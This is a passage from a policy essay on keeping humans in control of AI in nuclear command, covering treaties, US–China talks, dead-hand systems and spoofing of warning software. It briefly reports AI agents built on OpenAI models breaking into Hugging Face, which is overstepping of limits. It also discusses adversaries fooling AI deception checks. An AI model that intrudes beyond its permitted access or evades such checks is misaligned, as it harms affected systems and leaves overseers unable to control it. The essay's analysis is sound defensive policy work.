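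Pakistan's complaint about disclosure points to a real problem. A state with a small arsenal may depend on rivals not knowing how its orders travel, because a rival that knew might be able to cut the state off from its weapons. Explaining its command system is therefore riskier for such a state than for the United States, whose warning satellites and launch procedures are already described in public. Pakistan's explanation, as Mennesson and Harjani report it, did not oppose the principle of human control.

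Russia has put the least on record. It joined neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement, and in 2025 it argued about where to discuss the subject, not what the rule should be. It is reasonable to want the governments that run these systems to talk first, since they know what is feasible, but they could use the same argument to postpone a wider discussion indefinitely.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also agreed in it to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Human control of AI would be an obvious and undemanding first subject for it. But Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to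 comply with it, so it would be unwise to expect much.

Wider agreement has otherwise advanced little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed in May 2026, as the previous one had in 2022. Resolution 80/23 put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly session that began that autumn, but it is unclear whether members have voted on a new text. A year earlier, the United States had asked for nuclear resolutions to come up only every two or three years, so that states would not repeat "the same contentious votes every year". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes Resolution 80/23 as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed states and others.

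In the First Committee, Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still "elected to turn their back". The concession won no votes from those states, whose conduct the resolution addresses. It may have won some of the 118 votes in favour, and the resolution's value lies mostly in the size of that majority.

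### What the United States and China have discussed

Washington has shown more interest in dealing with China directly. During Xi's visit to the White House in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

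Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He did not list nuclear command among the subjects. The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly described similar dangers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

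His colleague Melanie Sisson did connect the channel with nuclear weapons. She distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Her sensible proposal addresses a danger that neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement mentions. If an AI agent from an American company accidentally entered a Chinese warning network, Chinese officers who found it might well mistake it for preparation for an attack. A prompt explanation from Washington could help correct that mistake.

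Notification would have to be very prompt, because a missile crosses the world in half an hour. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require notification. He also thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. Each of these steps takes time, and the company may not know what has happened. In July 2026, AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

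The channel therefore seems better suited to explaining an intrusion found in ordinary times than to stopping a launch in a crisis. In a crisis, a government planning an attack could even misuse it by telling its rival that a runaway AI was putting false missiles on the rival's screens, hoping that officers would dismiss the real ones.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The same article notes that in September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

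The leaders met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He didn't mention nuclear weapons in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

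If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement in that it also covers conventional weapons. It ought to include a nuclear launch, which is surely a major military action. But "involved" is weaker than "control", and the phrase "military decisions that SI makes" seems to imply that the machine decides while a person takes some part. Bessent was speaking in a television interview and probably didn't mean to draw that distinction, which is a reason to wait for an agreed text before reading much into his words.

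No such text seems to have appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It is unclear whether the dialogue included the separate session that the White House had promised by November, or whether anyone in Shenzhen raised nuclear command. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

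Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He pointed out that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of limits. This wariness applies less to human control of nuclear launch than to most AI subjects, because a promise not to let a machine start a nuclear war wouldn't hold either side back in the race to build better models. Promising to limit AI in early warning would mean giving something up, since both armed forces may hope to gain from it.

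### How could anyone check?

Arms control has usually limited things that inspectors can count. Under New START, the American–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could check how many warheads a particular missile carried. Software is easier to hide than a missile and quicker to build. A government could show inspectors a warning centre where officers see satellite and radar data separately and, after they leave, install a program that merges the two.

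Fear of spoofing makes inspection even harder. An inspector who learned enough about a warning model to confirm that officers could check its output might also learn how to fool it. The governments most worried about spoofing therefore have the strongest reason to keep foreign inspectors away from their software.

Even full access to the software would not show whether officers ever use their right to overrule it. Mennesson and Harjani list problems that states have yet to solve, including how to define control, what oversight means and how to ensure accountability without transparency. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argued that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such safeguards would at least be easier to describe to a rival, because they are more specific than a principle.

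The easiest measure for a state to take is the public declaration that the General Assembly requested. Its value depends on how easily a dishonest government could make it too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has secretly automated its launch decision. If honest states would declare human control 95% of the time and dishonest ones 80% of the time, the declaration should lower the rival's estimate only to 8.6% (0.08 ÷ 0.935). If the state instead offers evidence that honest states would provide 95% of the time but dishonest ones could fake only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall to 2.3% (0.02 ÷ 0.875).

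A declaration is harder to fake when it is specific enough to check against other information. A government could state, for example, that officers at its warning centres always see infrared and radar data on separate displays. This would reveal nothing about how its models work, but a rival could compare it with intelligence reports, the accounts of former officers and the government's own contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit's public call for software that can run "automated workflows" is the kind of document that would lead a rival to question such a statement. These checks work much better on the United States than on Russia or China, which publish far less, so American officials could fairly object that they would give their rivals more assurance than they received.

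Governments could also compare how they test AI without sharing the models. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would allow this if it covered military systems. American specialists might explain how they check a model for backdoors, or how they train officers with convincing false data. Chinese officers who adopted these methods would be less likely to react to false signs of an American attack, so the United States would benefit even if it never learned whether they had adopted them.

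Congress can check Correll's pledge much more easily than a rival can, because it can send its own auditors into a warning centre with security clearances that no foreign inspector will ever have. It could ask the assessors who already review the cyber security of nuclear command each year to report which steps between the sensors and the president use AI, and how often officers overrule it in exercises. A rival would have no particular reason to believe the published version, but American legislators would learn whether Correll's officers do what he pledged.

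## What pushes states towards more automation, and what holds them back?

A government could end human control of nuclear weapons abruptly by letting a machine order a launch, whether openly or secretly. Control could also fade without any change in the rules, if people still made the decision but software came to determine what they saw and which options they considered. The main push towards automatic launch is the fear of being unable to retaliate. States come to rely on software for warnings and advice because of more ordinary pressures, such as having more data than their staff can read.

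### The case for automatic retaliation

A leader under attack may have no time to decide, or may already be dead. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that new weapons make this worse. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and a RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone knew an attack had begun.

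Lowther and McGiffin proposed that the president choose responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the matching response and order the launch. This was one of four options in their article. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that they faced the same short warning and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their primary concern was not which option the country took, so their title is bolder than their argument. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

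Five years later the pair described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would show the president which of these responses best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on and announce during a crisis, it would carry out that response. Several differently designed algorithms would perform each task, such as judging an infrared signal, and people would step in if the results differed.

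Lowther and McGiffin are right that a president now faces this decision without having practised it, since presidents do not take part in the nuclear exercises. But a president could practise without any automation. Requiring several algorithms to agree should remove many accidental errors, because different designs tend to fail on different inputs, but it gives much less protection against a spoof that feeds them all the same false data. The prepared list is also a problem, because a president who has chosen one response to 20 missiles and another to 200 has not said what to do about 60 missiles in the middle of peace talks.

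The six-minute missile also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to, because it threatens the president much more than it threatens the silo missiles. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes, so one fired from off the Atlantic coast could reach Washington in that time but not the silos in Wyoming or Montana. A government can prepare for a president's death by giving authority to other people. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), American commanders had traditionally held authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed they were still in effect. He wanted the president to revoke them because an officer can misuse the authority or make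 a mistake. But an officer can also find out that contact was lost only because a communications link failed.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will depend "fundamentally" on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after being attacked. By that standard, the United States has little to gain from automatic retaliation as long as its submarines can survive an attack. The case for automatic retaliation is stronger for a state with one irreplaceable leader and a few missiles, because an enemy might destroy both together.

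### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a system. Engineers designed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to transmit launch orders after an attack had killed the leaders or cut their communications. It uses rockets with radio transmitters. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on the Russian arsenal, explains that these rockets would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Silo missiles could then launch without any action by their crews.

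This part of the system worked in a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. Blair later interviewed Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials corroborated key details. He concluded that the first missile was a command rocket that had relayed the launch order to the second.

It is less clear whether a person had to start the process. In Blair's account, the general staff would switch the system on in a crisis by sending it part of the unlock codes. If devices then detected both nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the general staff, the system would form and transmit a launch order. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest was "totally automated".

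Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, gave a different account a month before Blair's article appeared. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records him as saying that he and his staff designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the Communist Party official responsible for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, rejected it on a general's advice, and it was "never realized".

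The chapter on Russian forces agrees that designers planned an automatic mode and later dropped it. In the original plan, the command rockets would have launched unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. Officials thought this potentially dangerous because they might be unable to stop it. In the version that the chapter describes, a person at a command centre gives the order, and can do so without the leader only under three conditions:

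1. The centre has lost communications with the leader.
2. Sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.
3. The leader has authorised this kind of retaliation beforehand.

The evidence therefore suggests that there is a human at the end of the chain. Surikov is a strong witness because he was describing the rejection of his own design. However, the interviewer wrote up the conversation from notes, and according to the chapter there is "almost no information" about Russian nuclear command. The chapter also relies heavily on another work by Blair, so it is only partly independent of him.

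Even if a person had to give the order, that person may have had little control. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the bunker officers were a "human firewall" and that Perimeter "wasn't fully automatic", but that people disagree about whether the officers would have deliberated or just followed the procedure. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* notes that the person on duty might have been a government minister or a 25-year-old junior officer. Someone cut off from all superiors would have had few ways to check instruments that reported nuclear explosions.

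Perimeter may nevertheless have made a response to a false warning less likely. Hoffman says its purpose was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders and give them more time. Surikov said that informed Soviet officials preferred to strike first in a crisis because they doubted that their forces could absorb an attack and still respond. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Perimeter was also harder to spoof than the American system proposed by Lowther and McGiffin would be, because it required signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The American system would respond to missiles still in flight, which is what a false warning shows.

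Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said in November 2018 that Perimeter had been modernised, according to Russian Defense Policy, a blog on the Russian military. There is no public account of whether the work changed the human role. In May 2026, Russia reported to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, and called this approach "an immutable constant" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). This is the closest Russia has come to the Western promise of 2022, but "a decisive role" could describe a single officer in a bunker, and the passage doesn't mention Perimeter.

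### North Korea's law

A North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over the country's nuclear forces. If a hostile attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Kim has good reason to make this threat, because South Korea has openly planned strikes on the North's leadership in the event of war, and few of North Korea's weapons are likely to survive a determined first strike.

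"Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to launch or that a computer fires the missiles, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has built an automatic system. Standing orders would still be dangerous because the condition for using them is so broad. Perimeter, as described, required nuclear explosions on national territory, whereas the North Korean law requires only that an attack put the command system in danger. A conventional strike on a headquarters could meet that condition. A cyber intrusion or a forged report of Kim's death might also meet it, if officers who had lost contact with the capital took it for part of an attack.

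### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate its launch decision to frighten an opponent. Nuclear threats are often hard to believe, because carrying one out against another nuclear-armed state would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that a leader can make such a threat more believable by giving up some control over whether to carry it out. They compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car, so that only the other driver can swerve to avoid a crash.

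They tested the idea in three survey experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had then threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European members of NATO at the first sign that the alliance was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he ordered his military to carry out the threat, while in the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

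The first two experiments used members of the British public, each of whom read one version. The first survey stated outright whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed those sentences from the second survey to make it a harder test. The third experiment used British members of Parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

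| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% in both versions |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
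| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

Automating the threat did not make most people give in. In the first experiment, the share "strongly opposed" to using force rose from 10.9% to 20%, but between 42% and 47% still supported it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected an automated threat to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, which would have been bad for Russia, but they found no significant effect on either.

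The MPs gave the most puzzling answers. They were less willing to defy the automated threat, but thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that voters would more readily accept an unprecedented machine as a reason for backing down. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment tested neither. Their War on the Rocks commentary of August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but only the first experiment found both effects.

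The scenario also removes the largest practical obstacle, which is proving that the system is on, by telling participants that intelligence agencies have confirmed it. In reality, a rival can't see from abroad whether software is running. A leader could announce an automatic system and leave it off, and a rival that suspected this might ignore the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the claim needs only some chance of being true, and that a government could support it with a demonstration. That is reasonable, but if a rival is only partly convinced, the effect in a real crisis could be much smaller than in the surveys.

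A leader who really switched on the system would take a large risk. Suppose, as in the earlier hypothetical crisis, that a spoof that fools every sensor occurs in 1 hour out of 1,000. A machine that fires each time has a 51% chance of launching by mistake within 30 days (1 − 0.999⁷²⁰). Some leaders might accept that risk for a few hours to win a confrontation, and a third party that wanted a war would then know when to act.

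### How people could lose control without giving it up

Governments can come to depend on software without ever deciding to, through steps that each make sense on their own. For example, a warning centre starts to receive ten times as many tracks with the same number of staff, so it uses software to sort them. New analysts then learn to supervise the software and get little practice with the raw data. After some years, nobody on a shift can do the work without the software, although an officer still signs every assessment.

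Commanders already cite the growth in data as a reason for using AI. In a March 2026 statement to Congress, quoted by Kimball, Admiral Correll said that AI was "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and explained that it enables "the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams". The explanation makes his claim somewhat less vague, but it doesn't show whether those streams include missile warnings. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll told an intelligence conference in Florida that the United States must fuse space-based sensors with other intelligence sources to detect threats better. He also wanted new military tools in general to become capabilities "a commander refuses to deploy without". He meant that the tools should be that useful, but a commander who refuses to deploy without a tool has also come to depend on it.

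Missile defence also pushes states towards automation. An interceptor needs a continuous, precise track of its target within seconds, and weapons that manoeuvre in flight make such tracks harder to produce by hand. Correll told the conference that new missiles and glide weapons increase the need for integrated warning systems. A military that has combined its sensor data into one picture for its interceptors will be tempted to show the same picture to the officers who judge whether a nuclear attack is under way. This would save money and avoid confusion between two displays, but a bad track could then mislead the president as well as waste an interceptor.

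Joint planning of conventional and nuclear operations also pushes states towards automating advice. In October 2024, the head of STRATCOM spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for limits on weapons. If planners could combine any of 10 conventional strikes with any of 10 cyber operations and any of 10 nuclear options, they would have 1,000 plans. A staff could not compare that many in a few minutes, so software would have to choose the few that reach the president. Kimball warns of a menu of "adaptive targeting" options devised by algorithms. He also fears that faulty settings in software meant mainly for conventional operations could lead to accidental nuclear use.

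Competition between states makes it harder to stop automating. Correll said that the first nation to fully harness AI responsibly for sensing, planning and command would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". If rivals believe the same, each has a reason to adopt tools before it fully trusts them. Kimball says AI may also help a state track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival might then build more weapons, or feel pressed to use them early in a crisis. That would shorten the time for decisions and strengthen the case for more automation.

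Commanders argue that AI will give leaders more time. Correll said it can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, which gives intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. This is plausible for the days or weeks before a war, when software might detect unusual movements at a missile base. Extra days of warning would help leaders far more than the minute or two that faster processing might save after a launch. But an early warning can also be wrong, and a wrong one would make officers more likely to believe the next false alarm.

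Kimball said at an assembly of Nobel laureates near Rome in July 2026 that speed may endanger human oversight of both the key decisions and "the plans that support them". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that one theme of the discussions there was that AI might support human decisions and help to prevent nuclear war. The two views are compatible, provided that the armed forces give the leader the time that AI saves.

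Choices made now may be hard to reverse. Salem (2026), in *STRATCOM*, reports that Correll told STRATCOM's annual symposium in August 2026 that current decisions about nuclear modernisation would serve the country for "the next 50 to 70 years". If designers leave out separate displays for infrared and radar data, officers may have to work without them for decades.

### What holds states back

Leaders' reluctance to give up authority is probably the strongest restraint on automatic launch. Schwartz and Horowitz expect many leaders to dislike losing personal control, and a dictator has particular reason to worry about anything that could fire his weapons without him. But leaders who find the prospect of nuclear war hard to face might welcome a system that spared them the choice. In a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a launch button, and checked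 with his defence minister that it was only an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). Even so, Soviet designers made Perimeter's use depend on the leader's advance permission.

This reluctance does little to slow gradual automation. A president who lets software filter radar tracks gives up no formal power and may never hear about the change. The few legal limits don't cover such changes either, since American law protects the human actions that carry out a launch decision but not the human assessment of warnings.

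The risk of accidents also restrains governments, and seems to be why Soviet officials rejected Perimeter's automatic mode. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the automated flight-control system that contributed to fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American share values within minutes. Unlike a fall in share prices, the destruction of a city could not be reversed. Politicians may fear nuclear accidents less than voters do. In the surveys, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear use by over 13 points but had no significant effect on the MPs' estimate, though the experiment included only 117 MPs and could have missed a modest effect.

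Certification, the formal testing that a system must pass before it enters service, should slow both kinds of automation. A launch system is harder to certify than a new radio link, which engineers can test against a written requirement, because they can't test a launch system in a real nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge this difficulty when they contrast nuclear war with the board game Go, which a program can master through repeated play. Warning software is easier to certify than a launch system because engineers can test it on real rocket launches, although each retraining on a new missile should require fresh tests.

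But certification applies to particular products. A strict test could keep a poor model out of the warning centre and still miss the language model that helps an intelligence office draft its assessments. It also doesn't measure whether officers have stopped checking a good model's output. Kimball goes further, proposing to physically disconnect warning algorithms from launch authority and to keep AI out of nuclear target selection. Disconnection would prevent an automatic launch, but a false warning could still reach the president through the officers on the emergency call. The ban on AI in targeting would do more to limit gradual dependence on AI, because people would have to write the list of options themselves.

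### Why fear of spoofing can favour more AI

The risk of spoofing is a strong reason not to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. If software launches them whenever its sensors report an attack, an adversary who can fake that report can trigger a launch, with no person there to check another source or wait.

A spoofer can exploit even a partly automatic safeguard. According to the chapter on Russian forces, the Soviet system allowed a launch order to go out only after the early-warning system had issued a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, the leader needed the military to generate that signal by hand, so he could not start a war alone. But a spoof that produced the signal would have removed this safeguard when he was most frightened.

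Fear of spoofing and cyber attack can also be an argument for buying more AI for early warning. Correll told the Florida conference that adversaries use deception against sensors, tamper with hardware and software, and experiment with deepfakes, and that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its decisions. Analysts can't check thousands of data streams by hand, so a contractor can offer software that looks for signs of deception. This makes sense as a defence, but it raises the problem of how officers will treat a warning that has passed the check.

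In the earlier example of calm times with spoofing, there were 9.8 real warnings, 100 spoofs and 1 coincidental false alarm, so a warning had about a 9% chance of being real. Suppose software catches 90 of the spoofs, but also wrongly rejects 5% of the real warnings and misses the coincidental false alarm. It would then pass 9.3 real warnings, 10 spoofs and 1 false alarm. Each warning that passed would have a 46% chance of being real, which is a large improvement but still slightly less likely than not.

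Then suppose an adversary learns to fool the checking software, which now catches only 10 of the 100 spoofs. The chance that a warning is real falls back to 9%, but officers who don't know this will still treat it as 46%, or as near certain if the screen shows "verified". They would be more exposed to deception than if they had no software, because they would have stopped looking for spoofs themselves.

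A warning centre could reduce this danger by using the software only to raise doubts. The software would alert officers to signs of tampering but never label a warning as genuine, so if it missed a spoof, they would be as cautious as before. An adversary could exploit this by planting signs of tampering in the data just before a real attack, so that officers dismissed the warning. Dismissing a real attack is probably the better risk for a country with submarines that can retaliate later.
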